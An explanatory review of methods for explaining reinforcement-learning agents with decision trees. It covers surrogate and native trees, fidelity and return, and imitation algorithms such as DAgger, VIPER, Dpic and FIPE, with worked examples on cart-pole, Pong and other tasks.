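# Explaining autonomous agents with decision trees: single trees, altered trees and ensembles

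## Agents, decision trees and what counts as an explanation

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests in which each answer leads either to another test or to a decision. Researchers use these trees to explain autonomous agents, which are programs that take a sequence of actions to collect as much numerical reward as they can. Most of these agents learn by trial and error and store what they learn in a neural network, as thousands of numerical weights that nobody can read. Because a person can read a tree of a dozen tests, researchers can fit a tree to the behaviour of a trained network, or train a tree as the agent instead.

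Nearly all of this work concerns control tasks, games and simulated robots in which a few to a few dozen named quantities describe the situation. This restriction is often deliberate. For example, in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) chose test problems with informative inputs and avoided images because a test on a single pixel would explain very little.

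### The agent loop

Most of these agents are trained with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. In the manual for Gymnasium, a software library that supplies practice tasks, *Basic Usage* describes the method as a loop in which the agent observes its situation, chooses an action, and receives a new situation and a reward, until the episode ends. The agent learns only from the rewards and is not told which action is correct.

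The usual first task is cart-pole. A cart runs on a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the speed at which that angle changes. Each is a feature, a named quantity that describes the state. In the version that Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documents, the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step. The episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The total reward over an episode is the return, so the maximum return is 500.

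A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It may be deterministic, with one action for each state, or it may give each action a probability. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. An agent can also derive a policy from its Q-values by taking the action with the largest Q-value in each state.

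Q-learning, one of the standard training methods, estimates these values from experience. After each step it moves the old estimate a little way towards the reward just received plus the best Q-value available in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose the agent values "push right" at 80 in some state, pushes right, earns a reward of 1, and reaches a state where its best action has a value of 90. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 90.1, and the estimate rises from 80 to about 81. Q-values also matter to the study of trees because they show how serious a mistake is. If the two pushes have values of 90 and 89, choosing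 the wrong one makes almost no difference, but if they have values of 90 and 5, the agent will probably fail the episode.

### How a decision tree grows

A plain decision tree tests one feature at a time against a threshold, such as whether the pole's angle is at most 0.02 radians. States that pass the test follow one branch, and the rest follow the other. Each path ends in a leaf that holds an action. The tree's depth is the number of tests on its longest path.

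A decision tree with four leaves is enough for cart-pole, and Vos and Verwer print one and read it path by path. If the pole leans left and is turning left, the tree pushes left; if it leans right and is turning right, the tree pushes right. On the other two paths, the pole leans one way while turning back the other, and the tree again pushes towards the lean, which speeds the recovery. The two halves of the tree are almost the same, so the whole policy is close to "push towards the lean", but the small difference between them lets the turning speed affect the choice.

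Trees of this kind usually come from CART (Classification and Regression Trees), an algorithm that Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. It needs a list of examples with labels. For an agent, the examples are states and the labels are actions. CART looks for the one test that best separates the labels, divides the examples accordingly, and repeats the search within each part. To decide what "best" means it needs a measure of how mixed a group is, and the common choice is the Gini impurity,

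$$H = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the group with label $k$. A group with a single label has impurity 0, and with two labels the maximum is 0.5.

A set of ten cart-pole states, six labelled "left" and four labelled "right", has an impurity of $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. A test on the pole's angle might split them into a group of six, with five "left" and one "right", and a group of four, with one "left" and three "right". The first group has an impurity of about 0.28 and the second 0.375. Weighting each by its share of the states gives $0.6 \times 0.28 + 0.4 \times 0.375$, or about 0.32. CART makes this calculation for every feature and every useful threshold, and keeps the test with the lowest weighted impurity. If the tree stopped growing after this split, each leaf would take its majority action and the tree would be right on eight of the ten states.

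Growth stops when a group has only one label or too few examples, or when the tree reaches the user's depth limit. For numerical targets, such as Q-values or the strength of a push, CART stores the average in each leaf and uses the spread around that average instead of the Gini impurity.

The search is greedy, meaning that it picks the best test available at each step and never revisits the choice. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, warns that the result may not be the best tree overall, because finding that tree is computationally intractable in general (NP-complete). The classic hard case is an "exactly one of two" rule. Suppose the correct action is "left" when two on-off features agree and "right" when they differ. Splitting on either feature alone leaves both halves evenly mixed, so the impurity stays at 0.5 and neither split looks useful,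 although two levels of tests would solve the problem completely.

According to the same manual, trees are also unstable, meaning that a small change in the data can produce an entirely different tree. This is a bigger problem for explanation than for prediction, because two samples of one agent's behaviour may yield two different explanations of it.

### Copying an agent or being one

If a trained agent supplied the labels in the worked example, that agent is the teacher, and the tree learned from them is a surrogate tree. A surrogate tree imitates its teacher to explain or replace it. A native tree is itself the agent and learns from rewards on the task, without a teacher.

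A native tree shows the actual rule behind every action, but a surrogate shows its teacher's rule only where the two agree. A reader who sees only the surrogate cannot know where that is. This problem disappears if the surrogate replaces the teacher, because the tree that controls the cart is then the policy. Surveys make the same distinction in other terms. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) calls an explanation intrinsic when the model itself is readable and post-hoc when it comes from a model that has already finished training.

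*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) gives a practical reason to want a natively readable policy. In its example, a household robot has learned its owner's habits, and the owner then goes on a diet. With a readable policy, the owner could open the robot's settings and change the one relevant rule, which would be quicker than waiting for the robot to learn the change from experience.

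A tree can explain one action or the whole policy. For one action, the explanation is the path from the root to the leaf. *ReasonX* (2026) formally defines this path as a conjunction of conditions, which is the decision rule the state satisfied. "The pole was turning left and leaned left, so the agent pushed left" is a complete explanation in this sense. For the policy, the explanation is the tree itself. Vos and Verwer show that this can be informative even when the tree is too large to take in at once. In a harder version of cart-pole, the pole starts out hanging down and the agent must swing it up. Their tree for this task has 29 nodes, and its top tests divide the track into left, middle and right regions. A reader can understand the left and right regions without following the middle of the tree. On the left, the cart moves back to the right unless it is already moving left and the pole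 is far over to the left and still falling that way. The subtree for the right region mirrors this, though nothing in the training required symmetry.

Neither the path nor the tree covers everything people mean by "why". In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 participants watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and then wrote 240 explanations. Most referred to a future action that the present one made possible, for example that the agent trained soldiers so that it could attack later. A path through a tree lists the conditions that hold when the agent chooses, but not what comes next.

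### Fidelity, return and readability

Fidelity is the share of states, drawn from a stated distribution, in which the tree picks the teacher's action. The one-split tree above has a fidelity of 80 per cent on its ten states. A fidelity figure means little without the distribution. In an extreme case from *ReShap* (2026), one agent's recordings on the video games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner held fewer than two distinct actions, so a tree with a single leaf and no tests would score 100 per cent on them. When actions are continuous quantities, exact agreement is too strict a standard, and *ORCAID* (2026) measures fidelity by the average squared difference between the tree's action and the teacher's.

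A tree's return is the total reward it collects when it performs the task itself. Return applies to both surrogate and native trees, but fidelity applies only to surrogates because a native tree has nothing to copy.

Readability is how well a person can follow the tree and predict what it will do. It is the hardest to measure, and most papers count something instead, such as leaves in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026). Roth and colleagues assume that smaller trees are easier to understand. One of the reasons they cite is an early chess program that explained itself fully through a decision tree, which was so complex that chess experts had trouble understanding it. The assumption is reasonable, but *Distal Explanations* points out that Roth and colleagues did not test it with people.

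A single tree rarely achieves the best fidelity, readability and return at once. A plain tree cuts the space of states into boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Where the boundary between a teacher's "left" and "right" is diagonal or curved, the tree can only follow it in steps. Each step adds a leaf, so the tree becomes harder to read as its fidelity rises. High fidelity also doesn't guarantee high return, because fidelity counts all mistakes equally, while return depends on their consequences. For example, a tree that balances a pole may agree with its teacher in 99 states out of 100, but it will still drop the pole if the remaining state is the one where the pole is about to fall.

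When a tree can have only a few leaves, closely copying a good teacher may not be the best use of them. Vos and Verwer limited trees to 16 leaves and tested them at noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random. The teacher network scored 0.98. A surrogate extracted from it with VIPER, an imitation method, scored 0.67, and a native tree under the same limit scored 0.86. Sixteen leaves were too few to represent the network's policy, and the native tree used them for a simpler policy that fit.

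The sharpness of the conflict depends on the task. In cart-pole it nearly vanishes, because a tree with four leaves achieves close to the maximum return. The swing-up version needs far more leaves for near-optimal returns. Vos and Verwer give the number as 64 in one place and at least 128 in another. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) argues that the conflict does not arise in one class of tasks. However, it measures a tree's complexity by depth alone, and each test in its trees is a linear threshold function, which can combine several features, so a shallow tree may still be hard to read.

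Researchers have responded to the conflict in different ways. Some use a single plain tree, with one feature per test and one action per leaf, and look for the best one that is small enough to read. Others alter the tree by changing its tests, leaves, training or size. For example, the cart-pole tree in *CDT* (2020) reduces to one test on a weighted sum of the pole's angle and turning speed, close to the hand-made rule "push right if three times the angle plus the turning speed is above zero". If the pole leans right by 0.05 radians but is swinging left at 0.3 radians per second, the sum is −0.15 and the rule pushes left to slow the swing. A third group combines several trees into an ensemble, which selects one tree's output, takes a vote or adds the outputs.

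### From the G algorithm to a survey of the field

Tree-structured agents predate interest in explaining agents. In *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, Chapman and Kaelbling (1991) wanted an agent to behave similarly in similar situations without learning each one separately. Their G algorithm begins by treating all states as one. It gathers statistics on each input, and when the rewards differ significantly according to an input's value, it splits on that input and repeats the process in each part. In one test domain, G reliably found the optimal policy, while none of a set of neural network runs did. Later in the decade, the U-Tree algorithm split wherever doing so made the Q-values more accurate. Roth and colleagues remark that researchers in this line of work put no limit on tree size and valued small trees only for any gain in performance.

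The idea of fitting a tree to a neural network came from work on classifiers. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, which uses the network as an oracle that can label any example. Ordinary tree growing runs short of data near the leaves because each split divides the remaining examples. TREPAN generates new examples that satisfy all the tests leading to a node and labels them with the network, so that it has at least 1,000 examples before choosing a split. To expand the tree first where it copies the network worst, TREPAN scores each node by multiplying the share of examples that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. A node reached by 30 per cent of examples, with disagreement on a fifth of them, scores 0.06 and is expanded before one reached by 10 per cent with disagreement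 on half, which scores 0.05.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets, with at most 15 tests per tree. Fidelity, the share of cases on which the tree agreed with the network, ranged from 85.7 to 95.9 per cent. On heart-disease records, the network classified 84.5 per cent of cases correctly, the tree fitted to the network 81.8 per cent, and a tree that the standard C4.5 algorithm grew directly from the records 71.0 per cent. On a set of DNA sequences, TREPAN's tree was correct more often (87.6 per cent) than it agreed with the network (85.7 per cent), an early sign that fidelity and accuracy are separate qualities. TREPAN's heart-disease tree had fewer tests than C4.5's, about 12 against 17.5 on average, but more symbols to read, because TREPAN's tests can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".

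An agent's action influences the next case it sees, unlike a classifier's answer, so TREPAN's method does not work for agents without changes.

*Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) used trees in another role, to estimate Q-values from a fixed set of recorded steps. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The first round fits regression trees to the rewards alone. Each later round uses the same records, but the target becomes the reward plus the discounted best value in the next state, as estimated by the previous round's trees. The estimates therefore cover one more future step each round. Ensembles did well, and one type with heavily randomised splits did consistently better than another that was guaranteed to converge. Ernst and colleagues wanted good control, and valued trees for their speed and their tolerance of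 noise and irrelevant inputs. They did not set out to make the policy readable.

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and counts 17 works on surrogate trees and 10 on native trees. Trees are the most common form of surrogate in the survey, but only one of the 17 works deals with several agents at once. According to Saulières, four of the native-tree works did not aim at interpretability, including one by Ernst and colleagues and a 2004 work by K. S. Ng. Ng's work appears in the survey's text but not in its table of ten, so the number of native-tree works meant to be readable is six or seven, depending on whether one follows the text or the table. The survey came out in October 2026 but covers papers only up to 2024, and it omits Vos and Verwer's native trees, which fall within that period.

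## Extracting a single tree from a trained agent

The most direct way to extract a tree is behaviour cloning, which treats the teacher's decisions as labelled examples. The researcher runs the teacher for some episodes, records each state with the action the teacher took, and uses CART to fit a tree to these pairs. *ReShap*, from November 2026, still builds its trees this way, using every recorded state instead of a selection so that the tree reflects what the teacher does.

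Such a tree can match the recordings closely and still fail at the task. A good cart-pole teacher keeps the pole nearly upright, so the recordings contain almost only such states. Suppose the tree makes one bad push and the pole leans six degrees, which never happens in the recordings. The tree then takes the action of whichever leaf this state falls into, but CART chose that action to suit other states. If the action is wrong, the pole leans further, and the next state resembles the recordings even less.

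### Why more recordings do not help

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this drift can get. Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the teacher in a share $\epsilon$ of the states that the teacher visits. With $J$ as the expected total cost of an episode,

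$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ reflects the $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and the other reflects that one mistake can spoil every step after it. In an episode of 500 steps, a copy with a fidelity of 99.9 per cent on the teacher's states would make half a mistake on average along the teacher's own path, yet the bound allows an extra loss of 250. In some tasks the loss really does grow with the square of $T$, so the bound is not just loose.

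Extra recordings of the teacher don't solve the problem. In one of Ross and colleagues' experiments, a linear controller learned to steer a kart from recordings of a person driving around a track floating in space. The controller kept falling off, and more laps of data did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all very similar and contained little about recovering from a bad position. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the game exactly. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the training data had no examples of Mario right up against one, and the copy often got stuck there.

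### DAgger: labelling the states the tree reaches

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Applied to a tree, it works like this:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and fit a new tree to the whole collection.
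5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then test the trees and keep the best one.

In the cart-pole example, the data now includes the six-degree lean, labelled with the push the teacher would choose. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the teacher's job as judging whether it agrees with the learner's action and, if not, saying what the learner should have done. The method therefore needs a teacher that can label any state on request. A trained network can do this easily, whereas a human expert has to label thousands of states by hand.

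Early copies can be so poor that they mostly collect useless states, so Ross and colleagues let the teacher take a share of the steps that shrinks each round. This made little difference in Mario, where stages are about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The copy travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage when the teacher's share halved each round, and 2,980 when the teacher acted only in the first round. In the kart game, the copy no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

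DAgger's own bound is

$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on the states collected over all $N$ rounds, and the $O(1)$ term does not grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to $T$.

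*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which about 40,000 small policies were fitted to trained networks. These included plain trees, trees with oblique tests (tests on weighted sums of features), linear policies and small networks. Averaged over all the kinds of policy, DAgger again gave better copies than cloning, both on classic control tasks and on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The copies almost always matched the original networks on the classic tasks, but they fell short on average on the robots and on Atari games, even with the best imitation method for each.

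### VIPER: weighting states by what a mistake costs

DAgger's bound is weakest where $u$ is large. If one wrong push drops the pole and forfeits all the remaining reward, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound grows with $T^2$ again. The algorithm VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addresses this by using the teacher's Q-values as well as its actions. Each state gets a weight equal to its best Q-value minus its worst:

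$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

A state with Q-values of 10 and 9.5 has a weight of only 0.5, because the two actions are almost equally good. A state with Q-values of 10 and 0 has a weight of 10. VIPER draws the second state 20 times as often as the first.

Each round begins as in DAgger. The teacher acts for several episodes in the first round, and the current tree does so in later rounds. The teacher labels the states visited, and VIPER adds them to the collection. VIPER then samples a new training set from the collection, choosing each state with probability proportional to its weight, and uses CART to fit a tree to it. After the last round, VIPER tests the trees from all the rounds and returns the one that performs best.

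The resampling lets VIPER use CART without changing it. Suppose the collection holds 1,000 states of weight 0.5 and 50 dangerous states of weight 10. The dangerous states make up less than 5 per cent of the collection but about half of the training set, because each group has a total weight of 500. CART therefore gives the two groups about equal weight when it chooses its tests. The resulting tree matches the teacher less closely in states where the choice of action matters little. A state in which all actions are equally good has zero weight and never enters the training set, so the tree may choose a different action from the teacher there, but this doesn't reduce the return.

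### What the theory does and does not cover

Bastani and colleagues measure a mistake by the value lost, $V(s) - Q(s,\pi(s))$, where $V(s)$ is the teacher's value in the state and $\pi(s)$ is the tree's action. The average of this loss over the states the tree itself visits, times $T$, equals the return the tree loses relative to the teacher. VIPER replaces this loss with a cruder upper bound, which is zero where the tree and teacher agree and $w(s)$ where they disagree.

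For a general version of the method, called Q-DAgger, they prove that with high probability one of the policies from the $N$ rounds satisfies

$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T\epsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1),$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is now the weighted error and $\tilde{O}$ hides logarithmic factors. The factor $u$ has disappeared from the formula, but its effect remains inside $\epsilon_N$, because dangerous states carry large weights. The gain is that the loss grows only in proportion to $T$ if the copy is accurate in those states. DAgger's bound stays quadratic in such tasks no matter how accurate the copy is there.

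This guarantee does not extend to VIPER's trees. The proof needs a learner with a convex loss, for which online learning algorithms provably approach the best fixed policy over the rounds. Decision trees have no such loss, and Bastani and colleagues call their use of CART a heuristic. Later descriptions sometimes omit this qualification. For example, *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) credits VIPER with a return bound for the tree itself.

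Bastani and colleagues construct a task to show why counting disagreements can mislead. The states lie in a row, and the agent starts in the middle. Reaching the right-hand end gives slightly less than the maximum reward. To get the maximum, the agent must walk left and step down at the second-to-last state. If it walks past that state, it gets nothing. With nine states on each side, the maximum reward is 30. A policy that always goes left matches the teacher on nine of its ten moves but gets 0, while one that always goes right matches on only one move in ten but gets, say, 29.5.

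Comparing the policies by the value they give up correctly ranks the second one higher, but VIPER's weights would not. In this task, stepping down anywhere else ends the episode with no reward, so the worst action is equally bad in every state where either policy disagrees with the teacher. Those states therefore all have the same weight, and the policy that earns nothing still scores better on weighted disagreement. The weight measures the worst possible mistake in a state, which may not be the mistake the tree makes.

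Garrido-Merchán avoids the worst-case reasoning by computing the loss directly, in a grid world with a key, a door and 16,944 reachable states. The usual bound for a task with discounted rewards is $2R_{\max}\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a step and $\epsilon$ is the rate at which the copy disagrees with the teacher. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, this equals $20{,}000\,\epsilon$, but the total discounted rewards of two policies can't differ by more than 200. The bound is useless unless the disagreement is below 1 per cent. Garrido-Merchán's certificate adds up the reward lost through disagreements, weighted by how often the teacher visits each state. It was informative in all 15 runs and typically about 13,700 times tighter than the usual bound. The copy was a list of logical rules, but the proof needs only a deterministic policy, so it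 would also apply to a tree. In a task this small, the teacher can also label every reachable state once, which makes DAgger's loop unnecessary.

### The results of 2018

The best-known VIPER result is for Atari Pong, with seven numbers extracted from the screen as features. The teacher, a neural network that estimates Q-values (a deep Q-network), achieved the maximum score of 21. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten episodes each and produced a 769-node tree that also scored 21. Unweighted DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to reach that score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

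On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and achieved a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. On a version of cart-pole in which the cart also had to move right, a tree with a single test achieved a perfect return.

A binary tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, far too many for a person to follow. Size mattered less to Bastani and colleagues because they wanted trees that a computer could check. They later proved properties of smaller trees for cart-pole and a toy version of Pong. VIPER's weighting can shrink a tree by a factor of ten, but the result may still be too large to read.

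### How many rounds, and which tree to keep

In theory, the number of rounds Q-DAgger needs grows with $T^2$, where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. For a 200-step episode, that factor alone is 40,000. In practice, researchers run a few dozen rounds and rely on testing.

The testing matters because successive trees can differ greatly in return. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees*, Cichocki (2025) used DAgger on an inverted pendulum, which is cart-pole with a continuous push. Each round added 5,000 states to the training data. One tree achieved the perfect score of 10,000 steps, but a tree from a few rounds later scored 597, even though it had almost the same structure and a similarly low training error.

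Cichocki traces these collapses to the data. A good tree keeps the pole well balanced, so the examples collected while it is in control include almost no near-falls. The next tree may then get those states wrong. That tree drops the pole repeatedly, which adds near-falls back to the data, and the return recovers. The regression trees minimised average squared error, which weights all states equally. Cichocki suggests VIPER's weighting as a possible fix but did not test it.

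More rounds still improved the best tree found so far, until a tree matched the teacher. It is therefore better to keep every tree and select the best than to return the last one. The selected tree's test score will be somewhat inflated, because luck partly determines which of many trees scores best. Kohler and colleagues dealt with this by running their selected policies again on 100 new episodes.

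Choosing the tree with the highest return makes sense if the tree will replace its teacher, but that tree may not be the most faithful one for explaining the teacher. The two pendulum trees also show the limits of inspection, since a reader who approved the first would probably have approved the second.

### How large the tree may grow

Limiting a tree's depth or number of leaves keeps it readable, but it is hard to predict how large a tree a task needs. Cichocki's trees matched the teacher with 12 leaves on both the pendulum, which has four features and one action value, and the swimmer, a worm-like robot with eight features and two action values. The hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, has only 11 features and three action values, but trees with fewer than 50 leaves scored below 1,000, while the teacher scored 3,766. Even trees with 1,000 leaves scored only about 3,000. Cichocki suspects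 the hopper is harder because it has more features and because an episode ends when the robot falls.

Kohler and colleagues found a similar divide among Atari games when they used objects as features. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 features, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. Trees tended to do better on these games than the other kinds of policy did.

Imitation is also less suitable when tree size is strictly limited, as the 16-leaf trees for noughts and crosses showed. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) makes the same point.

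### Teachers without Q-values

VIPER's weight requires a Q-value for every action, which many teachers do not provide. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method, produces a probability for each action instead. Kohler and colleagues therefore used Q-DAgger only with deep Q-networks.

Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the action's probability in place of its Q-value. This follows from modeling an agent as choosing actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their value. If a teacher gives two actions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the state's weight is $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. If both have a probability of 0.5, the weight is 0. *ORCAID* describes VIPER and its multi-agent extension, MAVIPER, as limited to teachers with Q-values, but the half-cheetah tree came from a PPO teacher.

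The substitute's reliability depends on the model that produces it. A log-probability measures how strongly the teacher prefers an action, which may not reflect how much the choice of action matters. A PPO agent may push left 99 per cent of the time in a state where pushing right would work just as well, and the weighting would treat that state as critical.

A regression tree can also copy the agent's Q-values directly and then pick the action with the highest estimate. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) tried this on cart-pole in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, using trees of up to 63 nodes, and the return never exceeded 27 out of 200. One likely reason is that Q-values vary mostly between good and bad states, so the tree uses up its tests separating those states instead of capturing the small differences between actions.

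### Continuous actions

When the teacher's action is a continuous quantity such as a force, the fitted regression tree can output only one value per leaf. It therefore jumps between fixed levels where the teacher's control is smooth.

Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, examined the consequences on the inverted pendulum. Their teacher was a network trained with TD3, a method for continuous actions, and it balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps. Rather than let the tree collect data, they added random noise to the teacher's actions to push it into near-failures and recorded how it recovered. They also took more examples from the unstable opening moments of each episode.

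They then gave the tree a feature they call pole urgency, the pole's angle plus a constant times its turning speed. One test on this sum replaces the series of tests that a plain tree would need. The resulting tree had a maximum depth of 7 and balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes.

Return does not measure how the tree's control differs from the teacher's. The teacher held the pole almost still with small, smooth forces, while the tree rapidly switched the direction of its push and kept the pole swinging between two angles. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this chattering could wear out real hardware, and suggest smoothing the tree's output.

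They give the size of the swing as about 0.5 radians either way, which cannot be right because they also say an episode fails beyond 0.2095 radians. They describe the swing as mathematical proof of stability, which 50 simulated episodes cannot provide. They report no trial without the urgency feature or the noise, so it is unclear how much either contributed. Cichocki's tree, trained with DAgger on the four ordinary features, matched a TD3 teacher on the same kind of pendulum, so a high return does not require the urgency feature. That tree had 12 leaves, whereas a tree of depth 7 can have up to 128.

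A leaf can also hold a small linear formula, so the force varies smoothly within the leaf. Bastani and colleagues used such leaves in one cart-pole tree, and *ORCAID* combines them with oblique tests, noise-perturbed states and a DAgger loop.

Features can matter more than the algorithm when the task changes. Garrido-Merchán fitted trees to a teacher that had to fetch a key and open a door on an 8 × 8 grid, with exact cell coordinates as features. On that grid, the trees matched a list of nine logical rules about the relations between objects. On 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids, the trees' return fell to zero, while the rules kept returns of about 0.95 and 0.99. Garrido-Merchán attributes the difference to the features, not to the choice between trees and rules. On cart-pole, where such relations do not exist, CART and VIPER trees got higher returns than rules did in all 15 runs.

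### Changing what the tree optimises

VIPER treats every disagreement in a state as equally bad. With Q-values of 10, 9.5 and 0, choosing the second action costs 0.5 and choosing the third costs 10, but VIPER gives both the same weight of 10. Li and colleagues' method, Dpic, charges each action its actual cost. It relies on the identity

$$\text{return(tree)} = \text{return(teacher)} + \sum_s \rho_{\text{tree}}(s)\,A(s,\text{tree}(s)),$$

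where $\rho_{\text{tree}}(s)$ measures how often the tree visits a state, and the advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is how much better or worse an action is than the teacher's usual behaviour. At each node, Dpic adds up the cost of every action over the states there and looks for a test that separates states with different cheap actions. In the row-of-states task, this would correctly penalise walking past the step down.

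Dpic works from the teacher's recordings, so it uses the states the teacher visited in place of those the tree would visit. This is reasonable only if the tree behaves like the teacher, and a small tree often does not. On cart-pole, with trees of at most seven nodes, plain Dpic had a return of 112.5, against 167.8 for behaviour cloning. Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each disagreement with the teacher, which raised the return to 194.0. With 31 nodes, plain Dpic reached 199.2 out of 200.

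Across three control tasks and six tree sizes, some version of Dpic had the highest return in 15 of 18 cases. The comparison somewhat favours Dpic, because it included four versions of Dpic and three rivals, and the strength of the penalty was chosen based on return. In a fighting game and a driving simulator, the gains over a version of VIPER were much smaller than the spread between episodes.

In Pong, VIPER's tree scored −7.6 instead of 21 when it learned only from the teacher's runs, although its fidelity was similar. With Dpic's objective, a tree trained only on the teacher's runs performed about as well as full VIPER. It also stayed closer to the teacher's usual states, with a distance of 0.087 between its state distribution and the teacher's, against 0.345 for VIPER. This is useful for explanation because DAgger's loop can fill a tree with rules for situations that the teacher never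 encounters.

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that VIPER optimizes reward at the expense of fidelity, so its trees often fail to explain the teacher. Their method, FIPE, subtracts from the return a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the probabilities that the teacher and the tree assign to an action. After each round, it keeps the new tree only if this combined score improves. It also keeps a ranked library of at most ten trees and discards the weakest, to avoid a long test of every tree at the end.

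FIPE was tested on StarCraft II battles, including one with three soldiers on each side and one with eight. The tree was also replaced with a support vector machine, a classifier that is harder to read.

| Method | Wins, 3 soldiers | Fidelity, 3 soldiers | Wins, 8 soldiers | Fidelity, 8 soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| VIPER, tree | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
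| FIPE, tree | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

In the small battle, FIPE's tree agreed with the teacher far more often than VIPER's and won more games. VIPER's low agreement is consistent with its design, which gives little weight to states where the choice of action has little effect. In the larger battle, FIPE's tree agreed with the teacher slightly more often than the support vector machine did, but won less than a third as many games.

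## Training a small tree without a teacher

A small tree that copies a teacher can get a lower return than a tree of the same size that follows a simpler plan, as happened in noughts and crosses. The imitation gap, which native trees can avoid, is the difference between the copy's return and that of the best tree of its size.

### How copying wastes tests

Suppose a car passes ten numbered points on a road, and the point's number is the only feature. At points 1 to 4, the reward is 1 for driving in the left lane and 0.9 for driving in the right. At points 5 to 8, these two rewards are swapped. Braking at any of these eight points gives a reward of −4. Points 9 and 10 are pedestrian crossings, where braking gives 1 and driving on in either lane gives −4. The teacher drives in the left lane at points 1 to 4, drives in the right lane at points 5 to 8, and brakes at the crossings, which gives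 the maximum total reward of 10. A tree needs two tests to reproduce this policy.

If the tree can have only one test, CART uses it to choose the lane, splitting after point 4. The tree keeps left up to that point and right afterwards. It agrees with the teacher at eight of the ten points, but it drives through both crossings, so its return is 8 − 8 = 0. A tree that splits after point 8 could keep left until then and brake at both crossings. It agrees with the teacher at only six points, but its return is 4 + 3.6 + 2 = 9.6, because it avoids the penalties at the crossings and the choice of lane is worth only 0.1 per point.

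VIPER's weighting does not help here, because the best and worst actions differ by 5 at every point. Weighting each mistake by the loss it causes, as Dpic does, would find the better tree. However, Dpic calculates those losses from the teacher's Q-values, which assume that the teacher makes every later decision, so a route can look good even if only the teacher can follow it safely.

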